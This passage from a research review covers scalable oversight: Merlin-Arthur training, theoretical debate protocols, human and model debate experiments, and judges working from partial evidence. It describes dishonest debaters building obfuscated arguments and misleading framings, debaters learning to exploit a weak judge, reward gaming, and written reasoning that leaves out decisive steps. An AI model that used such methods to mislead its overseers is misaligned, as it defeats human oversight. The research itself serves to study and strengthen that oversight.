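*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth et al., 2025) applies the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur, the language model, may reply "Reject" if the text doesn't contain the answer. A program builds the other two players by hiding one sentence or word at a time and recording how Arthur's answer changes. Merlin then hides the 60% of the text whose removal least harms the correct answer, and Morgana hides the 60% whose removal most encourages a wrong one. Arthur trains on both versions and on the full text.

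The largest gains came on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. All of them have answers in the text, so ordinary training gave three small models no reason to learn to reject, and their soundness was only 24% to 28%. With Merlin-Arthur training, soundness was 90% to 92% and accuracy on the full text was slightly higher, but completeness fell from 98–99% to 90–94%. These completeness and soundness figures cover only questions the model answered correctly from the full text. On TriviaQA, soundness was no better than after ordinary training, and for one model it fell from 92% to 85%.

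Deiseroth and colleagues convert the completeness and soundness errors into a score for how much of the model's information about the answer provably came from the text. Some of their published scores don't follow from their formula. On TriviaQA, the smallest model had 99% completeness and 91% soundness after both ordinary and Merlin-Arthur training, which should give a score of about 0.55, but the published scores are 0.03 for ordinary training and 0.29 for Merlin-Arthur training.

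They also assume that κ and α are close to 1, arguing that heavily skewed data would be rare and that Morgana is as strong as Merlin. Another problem is that a language model may have memorized an answer during training. If Morgana removes the relevant sentence and Arthur still answers correctly, this is a success under their definition, even though the answer can't have come from that sentence.

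A later account by Parcalabescu, also called *Bounding Hallucinations*, closes this gap by requiring Arthur to abstain whenever Morgana has removed the evidence. The account includes a test on 100 legal questions about a German hydrogen pipeline, 22 of which the case file did not settle. A model with Merlin-Arthur training recognised 20 of the 22 as unsettled, and the same model without it recognised 11. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16 and the newer Opus 5 recognised six. Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy but gave 15 wrong verdicts across the 100 questions, compared with five for the Merlin-Arthur model. Each system answered each question only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

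A weak Morgana makes the guarantee too generous if α stays fixed at 1, although Parcalabescu also states that it can only make the guarantee too cautious. A weak Morgana misleads Arthur less often, so the measured soundness error is too small and the guaranteed precision is too high. Suppose both measured errors are 5% and κ is 1, but Morgana succeeds only a fifth as often as Merlin in the cases that matter. The formula then guarantees a precision of 0.90 with α set to 1, but only 0.74 with the correct value of 0.2.

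## What changes when debaters can make claims about features not shown?

In a feature debate, the judge learns only what the debaters reveal, so they must reveal 1,024 features to prove that all 1,024 items on a checklist are in order. People who disagree about a long document usually describe what it contains instead, and look up only the disputed passages.

Irving and colleagues designed a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. One argues for the right animal and the other has to lie. They can say whatever they like and draw rectangles on a blank frame to show which part of the picture they mean, but each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate.

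A single pixel is hardly any evidence that an image shows a cat, but the option to reveal it makes lying risky. If one debater falsely says that a pixel is green, the other can reveal it and win. An opponent who leaves the pixel hidden therefore effectively admits that it is green. This lets the judge rely on claims about many pixels even though she sees at most two.

In Irving and colleagues' example, the honest debater says that a small rectangle marks the cat's green eye. The liar can't deny the colour, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They now disagree about the colour of particular pixels, and revealing one can settle it. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left formal tests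 for later.

### Pointing to one wrong step

The same approach can check a long calculation. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers are below a trillion and must also state how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The debater then splits it in the same way, and after about 40 rounds only one number is left. The judge only has to add a few counts and check whether that number is prime.

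Irving and colleagues use such examples to explain a theorem that if both debaters play optimally, a judge with far less computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

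In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much the judge has to read. They define a rule's debate query complexity as the fewest bits (yes-or-no facts) the judge must read to reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest debater does. The bits can be features of the case or parts of what the debaters wrote. The debaters may write as much as they like.

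Their main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater states a whole argument and the other points to a single step for the judge to check. Suppose a circuit with *s* gates can compute the rule, where each gate combines two bits in a fixed way, such as AND. The first debater, or claimant, writes down the output of every gate. The second, or challenger, names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then its two inputs and its output. In total she reads at most

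log₂ *s* + 3

bits. This is enough because a wrong verdict requires at least one wrong gate. If every gate followed from its inputs, the verdict would follow from the features. The claimant can't invent features either, because the judge reads them from the case itself. If the claimant is honest, the challenger has no wrong gate to name.

In the checklist example, the claimant says all 1,024 items are in order, and the challenger names one that it says is not. Naming the item takes ten bits and checking it takes one, so the judge reads 11 bits instead of 1,024.

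For parity, the judge has to read only slightly more. Suppose 1,024 switches control a lamp that is on when an odd number of them are on. The claimant goes through the switches in order and, after each one, writes down whether the count so far is odd or even. If his final answer is wrong, he must have made a mistake at some switch, and the challenger names it. The judge reads the ten-bit number of that step, the result before it, the state of the switch and the result after it. That is 13 bits instead of 1,024.

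No other procedure could do much better. The judge reads one bit, then one of two others depending on the first bit's value, then one of four, and so on. With ℓ readings, there are at most 2^ℓ − 1 places she could ever look. If the verdict can depend on any of *n* features, those places must include all of them, so ℓ must be greater than log₂ *n*. For 1,024 features the minimum is 11 readings; the checklist needs 11 and parity needs 13. A judge who chooses which bits to read at random, and may be wrong a third of the time, still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

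Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the problems whose debate query complexity grows at most in proportion to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer advice of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the case.

In Irving and colleagues' theorem, the judge has to run a calculation on the whole debate. One half of the proof applies cross-examination to that calculation. The claimant can write it out and the challenger can point to a mistake in it, so the judge needs to check only one step. The other half uses the counting argument again. A judge who reads *a* log₂ *n* bits has fewer than *n*^*a* places to look, so a table of polynomial length can describe everything she might do.

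For a case with a million bits, about 20 readings is the minimum, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 is enough however complex the problem. Their formula would allow up to 43 if the judge's own calculation had a trillion steps. That is still very few, and proving that some problem needs many more would be difficult. Proving that a problem in NP needs log₂ *n* + 6 readings would also prove that it needs a circuit with at least 8*n* gates, well above the roughly 5*n* that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite as the best such result.

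### Three assumptions

These savings hold only if the challenger can find the wrong step, the judge checks it correctly, and the debaters and judge agree on what counts as a correct step.

The theorems assume that the judge never makes a mistake about a gate. A person checking the steps of an ordinary argument will make some mistakes, and the challenger can look for steps where this will happen. Suppose a judge would wrongly reject one correct step in a thousand. A random check would seldom find such a step, but an argument with 10,000 steps contains about ten, and a dishonest challenger can choose any of them. The judge's error rate on typical steps is therefore a poor guide to how often she will reach the wrong verdict.

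*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that some formal analyses of debate avoid this problem by defining the human's judgments as correct. That fits a standard based on the judge's own verdict, but only if she would judge a step the same way when she had time to think and nobody had chosen the step to confuse her.

Agreeing on the rules is easy in a circuit, where everybody knows what an AND gate does, but harder in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debates about physics puzzles with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later interpreted them however suited the point under discussion. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano save a copy of the debater at the time of each statement. The opponent can later ask the copy, which hasn't seen the debate since then, what the statement meant. They call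 this cross-examination too, and it also commits the debater to the whole argument in advance.

Dishonest debaters could also make claims that were each correct but misleading together. If the rules let an opponent challenge only individual claims, he has nothing to challenge. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to each round about which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in it. The opponent can choose to debate that question and explain what is misleading, but the judge still has to understand the explanation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the way a debater frames truthful evidence can affect how the judge interprets it, even when she has verified the right statement.

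### Errors that neither debater can find

The assumption that the challenger can find the wrong step has caused the most trouble. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems, both debaters have unlimited computing power. An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), does not require unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem alone would take, and the number of human judgments stays the same however long the task is. A person judging a contract written by an AI system would look at the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

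The debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Similarly, a physicist may know an answer from experience but need hundreds of steps to justify it to a layperson.

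Debaters can avoid writing everything out by dividing a claim into a few subclaims and expanding only the one they disagree about, as in the prime-counting example. The challenger then has to know which subclaim is false before seeing the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are flawed, and neither debater knows which.

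Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors but doesn't find them, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. Dividing the range again leaves him with the same problem.

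Both the honest debater and the liar can say that there must be an error somewhere. If the honest debater presents a long proof that the test works, the liar can reply that it contains a mistake he can't locate. The judge can't tell the two apart with a few checks, because every step in the honest proof is right and so is almost every step in the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than factors of a huge number. The physics puzzles worried them more. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all the questions they had been studying, and saw no way to distinguish them from honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that it supports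 his answer, then defends it with another subclaim of the same kind. After many repetitions, either the claim he is defending is true or he has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Honest arguments about the same puzzles were also long, and many could be undermined by a single error. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two that already had 20 to 30 claims, with much of the argument still missing. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of the final claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

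Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws. The argument must either be short or stay correct unless it has many flaws. If there is enough computing power to check every step, debate is unnecessary, because the debaters can write out their full arguments and a model trained to imitate a human judge can read them. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

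### Probabilities instead of accusations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the challenger's task. The claimant, called the prover, still divides a claim into subclaims. The challenger, called the estimator, now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to say which one is false. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose estimate he thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges what is left.

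Before the first round, the estimator estimates the probability that the prover's answer to the original question is right, and the prover earns a small reward that is larger on average when this estimate is higher. After that, the prover gains points only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more when the error is larger. In the last round, the human judgment shows how far off the estimate was. In earlier rounds, the scoring compares the estimate for a claim with the value implied by the estimates for its subclaims, so the estimator risks losing points if his estimates are inconsistent. Later rounds count for more, so that an honest prover who loses points early can recover them once the estimator's error is revealed.

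Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can call the conclusion false and still give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover chooses is almost certainly true, so the estimate is only one percentage point too low and the prover gains very little. The estimator can therefore do well by admitting that he doesn't know where the flaw is, whereas a challenger in the earlier kind of debate lost if he couldn't locate it.

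The same reply may also be a problem for an honest prover. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be it. This gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is off by only one percentage point, but it implies that the conclusion is certainly false. The prover again earns almost nothing, even though he is right this time.

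To rule out such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A step whose conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims has a ρ of 100. If the prover can find an argument with a small ρ and can answer all its subclaims, honesty is the prover's best strategy. If not, a competent estimator still stops a dishonest prover from gaining by lying, but the protocol will also reject some true conclusions.

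This only partly answers Barnes and Christiano, who wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, because prover-estimator debate rejects both when they are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think losing the honest ones may be acceptable if unstable arguments are mostly mathematical, since a proof checker such as Lean could verify those, leaving debate for empirical evidence.

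The guarantee also covers only averages over many questions, so the protocol can still get individual questions wrong. The estimator's strategy has to suit the particular prover, so a developer would need to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim, which limits each step to a handful of subclaims. A 2025 preprint also had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors fixed by changing the definition of stability.

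### Picking a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The claimant divides a claim into subclaims and answers each one. The challenger can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, and if the objection is correct, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

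In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose the claimant says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is in fact false, at most half of them support it, so he must be lying about at least a sixth of all papers. The challenger picks one of the papers that supposedly support the claim, and the chance that it is one of the lies is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

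Sixteen independent checks of this kind would have about a 99% chance of exposing a lie, even if he doesn't know which papers the claimant lied about.

When the majority is 50 of 99 papers, a single lie can change it, and a random check would have only a 2% chance of finding that lie. The challenger can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the claimant loses even if he told the truth.

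The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which is the same number ρ as in prover-estimator debate. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if all of them were wrong. The challenger gives each subclaim a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is ρ. He then picks one subclaim, each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, the claimant's wrong answers form a sensitive block, so the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

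The loan example shows how ρ depends on the case. Suppose a claimant says that an applicant passed eight of the ten checks. If the applicant should be refused, at least three of those passes are false. Giving each claimed pass a weight of 1/3 makes ρ equal to 8/3, so a random check has at least a 3/8 chance of finding a lie. With ten claimed passes, ρ is 2. With six, one lie is enough to change the decision, so ρ is 6. For parity, a single error always changes the answer, so ρ equals the number of features.

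An argument can have several levels, with each subclaim resting on further subclaims. If there are *d* levels with *q* subclaims at each step, checking everything takes *q*^*d* human judgments. One run of Li and colleagues' protocol takes a single judgment and exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, so the number of runs needed is roughly proportional to ρ^*d*. With 99 subclaims per step, three levels and a ρ of 4, a full check takes 970,299 judgments, while the protocol needs about 190 to catch a false conclusion 95% of the time.

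The protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate because it works for each question separately instead of on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The claimant still has to find a stable argument and know the answers to its subclaims.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can learn what the person would say only by asking. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ and every final question is different, a protocol needs at least 0.9ρ^*d* judgments to be right at least 95% of the time. In the three-level example, that is 58 judgments. The bound holds even if the challenger is honest, helps the judge and can see the entire argument.

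This is consistent with cross-examination, which lets the judge settle the 1,024-item checklist by looking at one item. In cross-examination, the challenger knows which item is faulty and tells the judge where to look. In Li and colleagues' lower bound, he learns about the items only by asking for judgments, so he has to search. The checklist has a ρ of 1,024, and finding one faulty item by random checks takes about 1,024 tries on average.

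Removing the opponent leads to a similar requirement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and develops methods in which a single model proves its answer to the judge. One of these works if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. Li and colleagues show that this condition also implies a limit on fractional block sensitivity. The other single-model method avoids the condition but requires human judgments to follow a simple algebraic formula, which real judgments are unlikely to do.

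### When human judgment is unreliable

Li and colleagues consider the ban on sensitive arguments natural when people have to judge the evidence. An overseer should doubt a conclusion that would change if any one of 50 uncertain judgments changed, even if nobody is lying.

The definition of stability lets us calculate how much to doubt a conclusion. If each human judgment has a 1% chance of being wrong, a conclusion one level up with a ρ of 4 has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. With three levels, the limit rises to 64%. These limits assume the errors fall where they do the most damage. If errors are independent, a claim that 66 of 99 papers support is almost certain to hold, because at least 17 of the 66 judgments would have to be wrong to overturn it. The risk is much greater if the judge has a bias that affects many papers in the same way.

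Some questions that matter to overseers have no stable argument of this kind. For example, an AI agent stayed within its instructions only if all its actions were permitted. A violation is easy to prove because the claimant can point to one forbidden action, which gives a ρ of 1. But if the log contains 10,000 actions, a truthful claim that all of them were permitted has a ρ of 10,000, and the challenger can have it rejected as too sensitive. To confirm such a claim, the overseer needs either a challenger who would recognise any violation or someone to check the whole log.

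## How well do real judges do with partial evidence?

The guarantees for debate assume a judge who updates correctly or checks single steps without error. Real judges misread evidence, lose patience and bring their own beliefs. The experiments closest to a feature debate over written material hide a text from the judge and let debaters who have read it reveal quotations. Software confirms that each quotation appears in the text, so the judge can trust its wording but not that the debater chose it fairly. The debaters can also argue in their own words, which they couldn't do in the games with pixels of handwritten digits.

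### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran 154 debates between people about science fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and most earlier readers who had only 45 seconds with the story had answered it wrong. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The judge could ask questions, stated how likely each answer was to be right, and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for every extra round.

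The judges were right in 84% of the debates after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story, or a little under 1,000 of its 27,700 characters. In 96 other sessions, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 74% of these sessions, although they saw more of the story (5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that advisers quoted more because nobody had reason to believe their unsupported claims. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if an opponent who has read the story doesn't refute it.

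Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, a language model. The model generated 16 versions of each argument, and the debate used the one that a rating model scored as most persuasive. The table compares the two experiments. The full-text figures for people are estimates.

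| Judges and debaters | No help | One adviser | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (2023) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| A model judging GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

These figures measure agreement with an answer key, not with the full-information judgment. The model judge erred on 24% of the questions after a debate and 7.5% with the full text, so its two verdicts differed on at least 17% of the questions and at most 32%.

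The adviser's results matter because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, an overseer in practice is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. An adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a harsh version of that situation. Worryingly, though, the model judge's accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiments fell as they made the advisers more persuasive, whereas it rose as they made the debaters more persuasive.

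### Quotes that were missing or came too late

Michael and colleagues examined every wrong verdict in the sessions between people, about two dozen with debates and as many with advisers. In 52% of the mistakes with an adviser, the judge never got the key evidence from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the mistakes after a debate, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 25% of these debates, the judge stopped after a single round, and in another 8% she stopped immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could answer her latest reasoning with another quote. The judge also overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the mistaken debates. A debate could have several of these faults.

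Khan and colleagues also read every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. The most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had picked poor quotes. In the theory of feature debates, each side knows which features will move the judge most, but real debaters have to guess, and some waste their turns. When Michael and colleagues had copies of GPT-4 debate each other, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotes.

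Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters between rounds. Extra rounds did not help a strong model judge, and the accuracy of a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, fell noticeably after the second round.

Restricting the debaters to quotations helped. Khan and colleagues compared debates with only quotes, only arguments, and both. The model judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, and the order was the same when a single adviser replaced the debaters. Free text gave the side with the wrong answer more room to invent an explanation that fitted. This doesn't refute the theoretical case for letting debaters make claims about unseen features, because that case assumes the judge looks up the disputed point. Here the judge could not read the story, so a false claim stood unless the opponent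 found a passage that contradicted it. Model judges also sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these results depended on the stories. It used three sets of questions with an article that only the debaters could read, and six sets without one. When there was a hidden article, every model judge except the weakest did better with debate than with a single adviser or an unaided guess. All the judges did best when they could read the article. A debate over quotations is therefore a useful substitute for reading only when the text is too long for the judge, and none of these articles was too long.

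Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. On the questions with hidden articles, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and the judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, the judges were much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen wrongly, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Because the adviser was usually right, trusting it led to higher overall accuracy on these questions than debate did. Debate would be more useful to an overseer who mainly wants to catch the rare wrong answer than to one who wants the fewest mistakes overall.

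### Debates without a hidden text

Recent experiments have moved towards debaters who are more capable than the judge but have no private document. Kenton and colleagues had found little or no gain from debate in such cases. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for people. Its 507 participants judged claims about ten developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger flight. About half started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question with two possible answers.

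The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but the judges ended only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for model judges were mixed. When no one had first tried to give them a false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though its decline was not statistically significant.

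*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, another criticises it, and a weaker model judges. Debate improved on a single adviser only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In two pairings of models that showed no benefit, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken, and accepted the criticism as evidence. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit. This resembles cross-examination, which helps mainly by showing the judge what to examine.

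Carro and colleagues cite work in which training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also cite the first evidence that training through debate can reduce a model's tendency to game its reward, compared with training on a model's feedback without a debate.

### How much of the source does a judge need?

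In the debate experiments, the selector, the arguments and the amount of evidence vary together. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho varied only what their model judges saw, using seven public benchmarks.

Seeing the source document affected scores more than the choice of judge did. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents, three judges scored 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it. The score averages the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing would score 50%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but scored barely higher without the document.

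However, the judge found almost as many errors when it saw only a small part of the document. In a test on 166 answers to questions, Kumar and colleagues showed it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim in the answer, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors that human annotators had marked, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. It also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, and so missed the target that Kumar and colleagues had set in advance. When they showed the judge only the other 89% of the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

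The judge saw the sentences most relevant to the claim, and nobody with a stake in the verdict helped choose them. When a claim is false, those sentences are likely to include the one that contradicts it, which an advocate for the claim would leave out first. The 11% therefore estimates how little a judge may need when the selector is impartial, based on one dataset and one judge. It doesn't show how well she would do with 11% chosen by an interested party.

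Giving a judge the wrong source could be worse than giving it none. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with a document from a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Mixing the true source with up to ten irrelevant documents did less damage, lowering the share of errors found by two to five percentage points. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

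Adding correct and relevant material could also make the judge worse. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find the false sentences in summaries of news articles. The judge's precision is the share of flagged sentences that contained an error.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Precision | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 80% |
| The article | 74% | 31% |
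| The article and a correct reference summary | 58% | 70% |
| The reference summary alone | 54% | 85% |

Adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of the gain in precision. Kumar and colleagues think the judge compared the two summaries, which is easier than searching the article, and flagged sentences that the reference happened not to mention. The judge's verdicts on the summaries were unstable in the sense used earlier, because adding true information changed many of them for the worse. But adding the reference improved the judge's score on questions with only one right answer, where a correct answer should match the reference.

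Partial evidence matters more when a system acts on the judge's reports. In another test, models wrote responses to instructions such as a word limit or a required format, and met 84% of the requirements. After they revised on the advice of a judge who saw only the responses, the figure fell to 70%. It rose to 87% when they were told to revise without any report, and to 88% when the judge also saw the instructions. On a smaller sample, a judge who saw a random 63% of the requirements brought almost the same improvement as one who saw them all.

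Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues recorded predictions with numerical targets in a private archive, so outsiders can't verify when they made them. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their target and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from theory failed. The large difference between judging with and without the source appeared across judges and datasets, and deserves more trust than a precise figure such as 98%.

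### Judges who see both sides and pick one

An overseer can have all the relevant evidence and still ignore half of it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had language models judge factual claims using evidence that human annotators had collected. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient, or conflicted. The annotators had judged the evidence to be conflicting for 150 of the claims.

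One such claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models read both parts and answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%.

The panel chose one side for 18.7% of the 150 claims. Four newer models, judging individually, did so for 21.3% to 48.0%. These judges had detailed instructions on when to answer "conflicting", including three examples and a warning not to reduce such cases to one side. When Xu only listed the four possible answers, the four models picked a side in 59% to 64% of cases.

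Xu then asked the same models, in a new conversation that didn't mention their verdicts, whether the evidence contained important support and important opposition. They had to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. These two models seldom reported a conflict where the evidence was one-sided and they had judged it correctly (8% and 12% of cases). The other two models failed a check Xu had set in advance, because they often missed conflicts they had reported earlier. The test therefore can't show whether they recognised the conflicts they hadn't reported.

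Another of Xu's tests makes it less likely that the new question helped the models detect something they had missed the first time. He had the models list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side in 27 cases, and in 18 of them its own list contained evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 still picked a side in 33 cases, and its list contained such evidence in 23. Writing the lists reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models, but partly because they also started calling some one-sided evidence conflicting.

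Combining judges has a similar drawback. In about half of the panel's one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence, one of the three models had declined to pick a side and was outvoted. Declaring no winner whenever any judge reported a conflict would have cut the rate of these verdicts from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it would also have reduced accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%. Confidence was a poor warning sign because it averaged 90% for one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence and 93% for correct verdicts on one-sided evidence.

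Nobody has independently checked the annotators' "conflicting" labels, and some of the disputed verdicts may be reasonable. For example, a qualification about a few patients might not matter enough to change the answer. But where a model quotes strong evidence for both sides and then reports only one, showing it more evidence is unlikely to help. A judge can therefore see every feature and still not reach the full-information judgment.

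### Withholding the decisive fact

On 35 claims that annotators had labelled as having insufficient evidence, the same models also answered "supported" or "refuted" in 9% to 29% of cases. They rarely mistook missing evidence for conflicting evidence when Xu asked directly, so they could tell the two situations apart but still gave verdicts in both.

In a criminal case, such a verdict could convict someone on incomplete evidence. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) study this risk in *PROSE*, for which they built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. The cases in each pair are as similar as possible except for one decisive condition, such as what the accused did or whether the accused was culpable, so the facts establish the charge in only one of them. Language models can find the accused guilty in both, which suggests that they respond more to a general resemblance to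 a crime than to the deciding fact.

A second set of cases withholds evidence instead of changing it. Each case comes in four versions:

| What the judge sees | Is the charge established? |
|---|---|
| All the facts supporting the charge | Yes |
| The facts without inessential details | Yes |
| Some relevant facts, but not the decisive ones | No |
| Only the accusation | No |

Unlike the third version, the second is meant to be a sufficient subset. Comparing verdicts on the two distinguishes a judge who notices the missing fact from one who distrusts short files. A judge who acquitted whenever the file was short would get the third and fourth versions right but the second wrong.

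Wang and colleagues tested whether wrong guilty verdicts by one model, Qwen3-8B, were correctable. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two cases of a pair when it judged both correctly. Adding this difference to its activity on cases it had got wrong could reverse 71% to 83% of the wrong guilty verdicts, depending on the kind of condition that decided the case. But the same change also weakened its correct guilty verdicts in the matching cases. It is easy to make a judge more reluctant to convict, and this can look like progress if one counts only wrongful convictions. PROSE, their method for editing the model, limits the side effects on correct verdicts. It made two models more sensitive to missing evidence than ordinary further training on examples did.

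When evidence is missing, courts resolve doubt in favour of the accused. This rule spares the judge from working out why a fact is missing, which people in the disclosure experiments did poorly. It suits criminal trials because a wrongful conviction is usually considered worse than a wrongful acquittal. An overseer deciding whether an AI system is safe to use could adopt a similar default and withhold approval until the decisive fact is on file. Models that know this rule may still fail to follow it, as Xu's results with detailed instructions suggest.

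### A model's written reasoning as partial evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer who reads it sees part of the computation behind the answer, and the model she is overseeing selects which part. The text can be very useful. Anyone who read the lists in Xu's experiment would have seen opposing evidence that the final verdicts didn't reflect. But the text can also leave out what mattered most, as when Llama 3 listed the words behind its verdict on a film and omitted the sentence that determined how to read them.

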